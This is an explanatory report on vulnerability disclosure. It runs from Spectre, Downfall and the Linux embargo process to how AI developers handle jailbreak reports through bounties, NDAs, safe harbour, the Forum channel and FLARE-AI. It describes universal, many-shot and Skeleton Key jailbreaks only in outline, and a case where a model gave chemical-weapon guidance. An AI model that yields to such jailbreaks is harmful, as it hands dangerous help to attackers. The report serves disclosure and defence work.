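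Over the following years, the overhead of protecting the operating system fell sharply. On a test that puts heavy demands on the kernel, Behrens measured an overhead of more than 30% on older Intel processors and under 3% on the latest. The newer chips mostly avoided the need for the old fixes rather than running them faster. The overhead of browser protection did not improve similarly. It was still 15–25% on a standard JavaScript test, because every processor in the study remained vulnerable to the attacks that browser protection guards against.

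There is little evidence on how quickly people installed the patches. Two weeks after disclosure, Bridgeway's *Only 4% of Enterprise Mobile Devices Are Patched Against Meltdown & Spectre* (2018) reported that at least 72% of more than 100,000 phones and tablets belonging to British organisations were still exposed, although updates were available for both Android and Apple devices. A survey by another security firm, Barkly, found that about 75% of companies had started patching and 4% had finished, according to MSPoweruser's *Only 4% of Enterprise companies are fully patched against Spectre and Meltdown*. Bridgeway sells security services and Barkly's figures are self-reported, so these numbers support little beyond the general impression that installation lagged far behind release.

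Some of the delay in installing the updates was not negligence. Because the updates had side effects, Manion advised users to consider carefully whether they needed them. He thought individuals, unlike cloud companies, might gain little.

Software developers were slow too. *Systematic Analysis of Programming Languages and Their Execution Environments for Spectre Attacks* (2021) examined compilers and other tools that turn source code into running programs, and found that only 16 of them had a fix for even one Spectre variant more than three years after the disclosure.

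### Have criminals used the flaws?

There is little public evidence that attackers have used Spectre. As of 25 January 2018, Microsoft knew of no attacks on its customers through variant 2. Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* reports that Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, found no sign of active exploitation over a three-year period.

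The timing does not support crediting the embargo for the lack of attacks. Secrecy could hold attackers back only until 3 January 2018. Soon afterwards, the discoverers published demonstration code while many machines were still unpatched. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, attacks should have followed once it ended.

The difficulty of the attacks is a better explanation. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, notes that the attacker needs expert knowledge and must share a physical processor with the victim, and that the data leaks slowly and unreliably. A criminal who wants passwords usually has easier options, such as a fake login page. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) accordingly judged the risk low for most users and the default patches probably sufficient. Those patches may also have deterred attackers, though no one can separate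 that effect from the attackers' lack of interest. The embargo deserves some credit for the patches that were ready.

Successful attacks could also go undetected. Cloudflare's researchers read a secret they had planted in another program on the company's live service, at up to 12 bits a second and with more than 99% accuracy. Cloudflare's system for detecting Spectre attacks missed this one because it acted only after a program finished, and the researchers' program could run for hours. The company has since improved the system and blocked the attack, but its finding of no exploitation still depends on its ability to detect attacks.

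The attacks have also become more practical. VUSec showed in 2025 that a customer renting space on Google Cloud could extract another customer's cryptographic key within hours. The method, L1TF Reloaded, combined two flaws known since 2018, both of which cloud companies had already patched. It was made public in a talk at WHY2025, *Spectre in the real world* (2025), which the programme presented as an answer to the common criticism that such attacks are impractical.

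### Patches for one variant at a time

L1TF Reloaded worked because the original patches had blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. It relied partly on a code fragment that developers had left in place because it was not dangerous enough by itself. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a review of five years of defences, found the same pattern more widely. Software fixes often targeted the best-known variants and failed against others. They could also slow programs substantially, with a reported slowdown of 36% for one compiler technique that protects only against variant 1.

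Researchers kept finding new variants. They had published three more by the time of Manion's testimony in July 2018, and Foreshadow followed in August. Fully fixing some variants reduced performance more than the industry would accept. Complete protection from one family, Microarchitectural Data Sampling, requires turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. Linux leaves hyperthreading on by default, even on vulnerable chips.

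In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich announced Branch Privilege Injection, which affects all modern Intel processors, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Expose New Intel CPU Flaws Enabling Memory Leaks and Spectre v2* (2025). VMScape, a variant 2 attack that breaks out of a virtual machine, also appeared that year. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* reports that the researchers who discovered VMScape immediately proposed a fix, which Linux adopted with little loss of speed.

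The first round of patches left out RISC-V, an open processor design that many people assumed was too simple to be vulnerable. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested all the commercially available RISC-V processors that reorder instructions for speed and found that all of them were vulnerable to Spectre. Mitigations were still largely absent eight years after the original disclosure. The researchers wrote patches for Linux, and the kernel's developers have accepted several of them.

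### Downfall, a year-long embargo

Chip makers did not shorten their embargoes in response. On 24 August 2022 the security researcher Daniel Moghimi reported a flaw to Intel that he called Downfall. The flaw was in Gather, an instruction that speeds up the collection of data scattered around memory. When run speculatively, Gather could leak the contents of internal registers that other programs had used. Moghimi (2023) took two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys from another user of the same processor core, and found that it defeated all previous defences. Affected chips had been on sale since 2014.

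Intel asked for secrecy until August 2023 and released new microcode on August 8, 349 days after the report. That was more than four months longer than the Spectre embargo, although the flaw affected only one company's products. AMD took 65 days that summer to fix Zenbleed, a leak in one of its processor designs. AMD may have had the easier job, partly because its fix did not measurably slow programs, while Intel's slowed some by up to 50% (Google, 2023).

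A year was not enough time to finish the patches. SC Magazine's *Downfall flaw leaves most Intel CPUs open to nearly undetectable attack* reported that computer makers still had to pass the microcode on to their customers, and that some specialised patches were another month away. Intel's newer processors were immune, apparently by luck, since the first of them went on sale almost a year before Moghimi reported the flaw. A company buying servers during the embargo could therefore have chosen safer chips if it had known. Users also had no good way to watch for attacks in the meantime, because Downfall looks much like normal activity and ordinary antivirus software cannot detect it.

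### The Linux kernel's written procedure

Linux developers, who had suffered from Intel's improvised arrangements in 2017, wrote down their own terms. The kernel documentation page *Embargoed hardware issues* sets up a small team, separate from the one that handles ordinary software bugs, to receive reports of hardware flaws. The hardware team's members are Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner. The team is not a legal body and cannot sign non-disclosure agreements, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Anyone who breaks it loses access to the current case and all future ones. *Embargoed hardware issues* argues that this is a strong deterrent in a community that depends on reputation.

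Under this process, the company reporting a flaw gets an encrypted mailing list for that case and a list of the developers who will initially work on it. In return, it should name everyone else it has told or plans to tell. This addresses the complaint that Intel had kept Linux distributors from talking to each other. If the developers need another expert, they can add one unless the company objects within five working days. The developers write and review patches in a private copy of the code until the parties agree on a release date.

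The embargo should last only as long as the technical work requires. The document rejects extensions to suit conference talks, since developers must keep reworking unpublished patches as the rest of the kernel changes. Secrecy also bars participants from using shared facilities, such as their employers' automated testing systems, that would help catch a bad patch.

When the embargo ends, everyone gets the fixes at the same moment. Some people evidently hoped for early warning, because in 2023 Cook changed the kernel's *Documentation* to say explicitly that the process includes none, citing a "repeated misunderstanding" about the purpose of the list. Releasing the fixes to everyone at once is fairer, at least on paper, than the selective briefings of 2017, but it rules out Manion's idea of preparing hospitals and power companies shortly before publication. The process also binds only those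 who take part, so a chip maker can still brief its largest customers separately.

### What seven months of secrecy bought

In the months before January 2018, Microsoft brought together researchers from across the company, hired Anders Fogh, an outside specialist in processor side channels, and worked out a classification of the attacks and possible fixes that others could build on (Microsoft, 2018). Customers of the largest cloud providers were mostly protected before attackers had working code. Katie Moussouris, who used to coordinate disclosures at Microsoft, called the effort "utterly massive" in Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. The article praised the coordination warmly, but it appeared within about a week of the disclosure, before Intel withdrew its microcode or anyone had reported the hole in Windows 7.

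The industry could have had some of this protection sooner. The main defence against Meltdown grew out of KAISER, which was public before the embargo began. Linux developers turned it into a finished patch in roughly ten weeks once they knew why it mattered, so the first five months of the embargo did not help them.

More secrecy would not have repaired the chips already in people's computers or persuaded their owners to install updates. It also did not make the patches reliable. Intel had more than seven months' notice, and its patches were still faulty. Testing by more people might have caught the restarts and the wrong permission bit, but each extra tester could have leaked the secret. The companies chose to protect the secret, and their customers found many of the faults after the patches were released.

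## Where someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, and on what terms

Jann Horn knew which companies to tell about Spectre and how long they would normally have to fix it. The process is seldom as clear for people who find jailbreaks. Some AI developers have no proper channel for reporting them, and others pay for a report only if the finder has already promised not to talk about it.

### Which companies accept reports

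*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists, because many firms that advertise AI make little use of it. They then searched the companies' websites, the contact files that sites publish for security researchers, and bug bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

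They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a formal programme that accepted reports without paying for them. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build AI models, only 8% had no channel, but just under half mentioned AI.

Most companies that mentioned jailbreaks in their policies excluded them, so their reporting channels don't help someone who finds one. Of 11 mentions of jailbreaks, eight were exclusions. Companies also excluded false statements by a model in six cases out of seven, and harmful output in 12 out of 22. But every company that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model without permission. These numbers are small, so a few policy changes would alter the proportions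 a good deal.

The companies' most common reasons for an exclusion were that the reporter could not show any real impact on security, or that the model was behaving as expected. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Jailbreaking a chatbot does not give the user access to anyone else's account, but Google's argument leaves out the people whom that user might go on to harm. Bug bounties were developed to protect a company's systems and customers. Model extraction fits that purpose because it threatens the company's own property, whereas a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon mostly threatens people with no connection to the company.

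Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents. Most of the incidents they examined involved content that AI systems produced, while the companies' policies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

### What the largest developers offer

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws in the usual sense, such as hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). It excluded jailbreaks from this programme too, and pointed people who find them to private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

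In July OpenAI (2026) made its main private campaign, which concerns biology, permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to speak about what they find. Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to find one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI promised the full reward, then $25,000, only to the first person to succeed. The NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so someone who finished second could earn nothing and still be bound by it.

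Anthropic has a similar programme covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Less than a month later, it moved the participants to a successor programme.

Anthropic took a quite different approach to cyber jailbreaks. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the programme's terms as unusually open.

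| | OpenAI: biology | Anthropic: CBRN | Anthropic: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Invited researchers | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in May 2025 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

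Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because of how severe the risks are. The timing supports their view, but the subject matter may also have played a part. Anthropic argues that publishing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen in the same way.

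Researchers outside the bounties can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic. The terms of its main public bounty, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. An Anthropic help page, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, also links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, at least for Anthropic, when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has "nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers". But they can say from experience that such reports don't always reach the right team. They have had to contact people they knew inside the companies to get attention, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

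Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less. Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000 before bonuses, but excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks users to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they had nowhere to describe a method and received no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that it may take no action.

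Google's reason is that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Research by one of the two critics gives this some support. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, using combinations of simple public techniques. A company that paid for each of them could spend a lot without making its safeguards much better. The critics reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, its argument only justifies not paying for reports. It doesn't justify making someone who can get a model to help with a chemical weapon report it with a thumbs-down.

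Meta limits its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

In its security contact file, xAI directs people with jailbreaks to a safety email address, separate from its bounty. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises to take "every report seriously". Barton-Cooper emailed the address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

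Someone at xAI may have read the report and acted on it, even though the finder's one email went unanswered. But without a reply, the finder could not judge whether the danger had passed or whether to warn someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal motive for such silence, since a record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. Legal scholars raised that worry in 2024, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains why xAI did not reply.

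Someone who finds a jailbreak can also sell it to an outside buyer such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. These payments are at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak.

### Who grades the report

If a developer accepts a report, it decides how serious the jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often use criteria that outsiders cannot see, and that a finding one company treats as very serious may barely interest another. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate findings as less serious. Even with FAR.AI, which works with many of them, developers have disputed its severity ratings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. Developers do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

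Both authors work in the field they want to reform. They call for paid, year-round programmes that give researchers public credit, which would benefit people in their position. Their account of how developers respond also rests mainly on their own experience. However, the companies' pages confirm much of what the authors report about formal terms, including OpenAI's NDA and xAI's separate address for jailbreaks.

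They want each developer to publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an outside biologist or security expert to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with several other companies, which is a start on common criteria.

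Publishing a rubric for biological jailbreaks that is precise enough to settle disputes would also show attackers which answers experts consider most useful. A developer could avoid much of this risk by publishing the general standard and showing the detailed rubric only to the expert who hears appeals, but finders would then have to trust that expert.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things the developer's usage policy forbids. In ordinary security research, testers rely on a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its research rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

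Many of these policies exclude jailbreaks, and it is often unclear whether the promise covers excluded work. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to pursue people who do good-faith research "in accordance with this Policy". It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the policy's scope, then welcomes reports of jailbreaks a few lines later. A tester who reports one therefore cannot be certain of the protection. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide by itself who acted in good faith.

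Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find, but do not describe any developer suing a researcher. If researchers do have this fear, the damage would be hard to measure, because it would consist of tests they never ran or never reported.

Researchers have criticised AI companies for not offering safe harbours and have called for standard reporting procedures and legal protection. To be useful, a safe harbour would have to cover jailbreak testing explicitly. It would also have to protect testers' accounts, since a developer can stop research by suspending access, without going to court. Even then, one company's promise would not bind a prosecutor or another developer on whose model the tester tried the same jailbreak.

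Developers can reasonably object to a broad promise, because a criminal and a tester may send the same requests. One possible limit comes from Anthropic's existing rules for ordinary security flaws, which allow researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to show that it exists. This is harder to apply to a universal jailbreak, because a tester can prove that it is universal only by getting several harmful answers. OpenAI's five fixed questions are a sensible compromise, since they limit how much dangerous material a tester has to collect. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also check submitters' identities, which would help separate testers from criminals.

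### The British principles

In September 2025 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published advice on programmes that accept reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they pay for them. *From bugs to bypasses* is about how far methods from cybersecurity can help with AI safeguards. It draws partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest to break AI agents.

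Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles:

- The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it invites outsiders.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

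The two bodies also want developers to have mature security and disclosure processes before they start. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers without these processes might mishandle the reports they receive.

By these standards, OpenAI's biology programme has a clear scope. Google's feedback buttons do badly on tracking because they leave the sender with nothing to follow up with. But the principles mostly concern running a programme efficiently and do not settle the main arguments between developers and finders. NCSC and AISI left open how to judge severity, what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

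They also warned that a programme does not by itself make a model safer, and that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. That workload gives developers a practical reason to restrict who takes part. Anthropic said it kept its 2025 weapons bounty to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. That is a reason to limit the number of participants, but not to forbid them to speak afterwards.

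### An NDA without an end and an embargo with a date

The companies that worked on Spectre also had to keep quiet, and some signed NDAs, but they always had a date when the secrecy was due to end.

The weapons bounties set no date after which a finder may publish. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. The finder therefore cannot pressure the developer by preparing to publish, or tell anyone if the repair takes a year or never happens. Coordinated disclosure depends on a deadline, and without one the developer alone decides how urgent the repair is. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft disclosure coordinator, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it.

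Developers nevertheless have a strong case for keeping some of this material secret. Users could install patches once the Spectre flaws were public, but only the developer can block a jailbreak of a hosted model. Even after the developer blocks it, instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, and the same prompt may work on another company's model. Publishing the prompts would also spoil test questions that the developer wants to reuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge the danger of early publication and would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers.

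None of this requires anyone to hide that someone found a jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* publicly describes an earlier contest, in February 2025, to find universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. It shows that a company can allow some public discussion of this kind of testing.

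Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments, and tell other developers when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. This would restore much of the effect of the old deadline, because a developer that had done nothing by the end of the period would face embarrassment, and an attacker would learn little from a general description. Someone would still have to decide how much detail is too much, particularly when the technique is simple enough to guess from a summary.

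Anthropic's cyber programme has no NDA and allows publication. In its main bounty, Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to coordinate the timing and requires them to wait for its written confirmation. That is much better for the finder than permanent silence. But the main bounty sets no date after which a researcher may publish without Anthropic's agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention none in the cyber programme. Finders in the main bounty therefore have less control over timing than Project Zero had in 2017, when the vendors had to ask it for more time.

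Strict terms may also drive away the people developers most want to hear from. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who was interested in the work wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". Forum commenters are not a representative sample of skilled testers. Still, the NDA binds only the researchers willing to sign it. Anyone who declines can still post a jailbreak on social media before the developer has seen it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many do.

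## Telling several AI developers and governments about one jailbreak

Reporting a jailbreak to one company may protect only that company's users, because the same method often works on competitors' models. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers have repeatedly asked Shayne Longpre's team where to report flaws that affect several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

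### Why a jailbreak can work on several models

Developers train their leading models on overlapping collections of text, then use similar, widely known methods to make them refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak that exploits a general weakness of those methods, rather than a quirk in one product, can work on several models with little change. Some developers also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards.

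A universal jailbreak may work on only one company's model, though people sometimes confuse it with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The disclose.io newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) called such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", because so many other companies' products rely on the model. But OpenAI can protect most of those companies at once by changing its model.

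When a jailbreak works on models from both OpenAI and Google, each company has to fix its own models. This is a horizontal supply chain, the kind CERT/CC finds hardest to coordinate, and it is the closest match in AI to Spectre. Competitors have the same weakness because they made similar design choices, and whoever publishes first exposes every company that hasn't finished its fix.

The precedent fits imperfectly because AI companies' defences differ more than processors did. FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Someone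 who finds a jailbreak therefore can't assume that every developer needs a warning. Finding out which ones do may mean trying the jailbreak on each model, in breach of each company's usage rules.

### How finders handled four attacks in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack they had developed on open-weight models. It also worked, to varying degrees, on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They told the companies before publishing but did not say how long before. The companies could block the examples in the paper, but the researchers also released their code, so anyone could generate new ones.

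A team including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini followed the conventions of software security more closely. In July 2023 they found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, which is the period Project Zero normally allows. They also sent a draft to the developers of the open models they had studied. By early December ChatGPT was flagging their request as a possible breach of its rules. The researchers had warned that blocking a single request would not stop the model from memorising its training data.

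The other two finders were AI companies. Anthropic published its paper on "many-shot" jailbreaking in April 2024, after confidentially briefing academics and competing developers. It had already added protections to its own models, and reported that one of these protections cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in a test. Microsoft disclosed a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key on 26 June 2024. It had tested the method in April and May on models from six other companies, so those companies can have had at most about three months' notice. Microsoft said it had told other AI providers and updated its products, including its Copilot assistants.

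In all four cases, the finders decided whom to tell, apparently without a neutral coordinator. Only the training-data team announced a fixed period of notice. The arrangement worked tolerably for finders whom the big developers already knew, but an unknown researcher with a similar discovery would have had more trouble reaching the right people. The arrangement also left the public with little evidence of what the other companies did with the warnings.

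### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The largest American developers have since set up their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose executive director is Meserole. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They had spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover.

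Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as likely attackers, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Very little is public about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members use their information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data for requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes. The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared, the typical delay or an example of a resulting fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much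 they do. Keeping the jailbreaks secret is sensible, but publishing an annual count would hardly help an attacker.

Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Forum, because Longpre's team consulted experts only a few months after the members had signed the agreement, and outsiders wouldn't see a confidential exchange. But the agreement is voluntary, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't count on the others hearing about it. The non-disclosure agreements for the weapons bounties don't make clear whether researchers can tell the other members themselves.

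Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member of the Forum. The Forum has said it will try sharing with other leading AI companies, which would at least help with SpaceXAI's absence. Membership also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply came from Google, a member.

Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share. They also want to know when the public could obtain information they voluntarily give to government agencies. Competitors who discuss their products in private have to worry about antitrust law even when the subject is safety, and a jailbreak report released through a records request could do the same damage as a leak.

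### What governments hear

Companies mostly decide for themselves when to tell a government about a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing officials about new abilities, threats or early test results, and says these exchanges may be informal and continuous. Anthropic went further after Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards and the US government restricted access to the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the United States, but no other country, that it would quickly notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards so that officials could have them tested independently.

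Anthropic also promised to take part in a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the help of other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, covers finding and checking vulnerabilities, avoiding duplicate scanning and distributing patches, but does not mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would be a suitable place to report a flaw that an AI model found in a hospital's software, but probably not a way of making the model give forbidden help.

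The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities but gave no figures. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that little more was public a month later. Participation is voluntary, and reports arrive through VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Software sorts the reports before CERT/CC's staff consider them.

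Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also doubted that the Treasury had the relationships it needed, since researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC. Still, she thought that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if done well. She wanted the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in.

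CERT/CC also takes reports about AI systems directly. Its form covers any company's products and lets the finder stay anonymous. Longpre and colleagues note that CERT/CC has begun to fit AI vulnerabilities into its normal process, but that people who report AI flaws still underuse it. They don't say how many jailbreaks it has handled. Many AI researchers have never heard of coordinators like CERT/CC, and those who have may be unsure whether it accepts jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

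### FLARE-AI, one form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to spare finders some of this work. It is an open-source reporting form for flaws in any AI system, which the team released in July 2026. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security coordinators and databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team identified five problems:

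- **Finding the right channel.** Many researchers did not know that the channels existed or which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- **Knowing what counts.** Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them differently. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.
- **Asking for the right details.** The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for its version or how the finder had reached it, which a developer needs to know to reproduce the flaw.
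- **Passing reports on.** Finders often had to give much the same information to each affected company. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public.
- **Handling illegal evidence.** If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the proof may itself be a crime. Few systems warned finders about this.

The consultation also showed that finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields and shows the others, up to about 30 in all, when they are relevant.

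The form has eight steps. The first contains three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two determine which questions come next. In the second step, the finder enters contact details and identifies the affected systems. Later steps cover the flaw, its effects and any evidence, with links to company policies the flaw might violate.

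In the final step, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw. The finder can download the report and send it privately, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases and have FLARE-AI deliver it. The software can convert the report into the formats different recipients use, including CERT/CC's. A finder with a jailbreak that works on models from four companies could then notify all four, and CERT/CC, with one submission.

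CERT/CC, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that helped design FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their systems to it. But FLARE-AI cannot make a developer read a report, agree that the problem is serious or fix it. A better form would probably not have got Barton-Cooper more than the automatic reply xAI sent him. CERT/CC can press a company that doesn't respond, but it cannot order the company to fix the problem.

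By default, FLARE-AI also keeps no copy of the reports, so there is no central store for attackers to break into. But this means that nobody running FLARE-AI has a full record of the case, sets a common publication date or notices when one developer out of four hasn't answered. The finder has to do this or persuade a coordinator to. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

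### A proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give these jobs to an independent organisation. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from researchers and ordinary users, after checking their identities. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and outside specialists would examine the models' most dangerous answers. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the "relevant government entities" at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. During the embargo, it could hold shared examples for developers to use in training their safety classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

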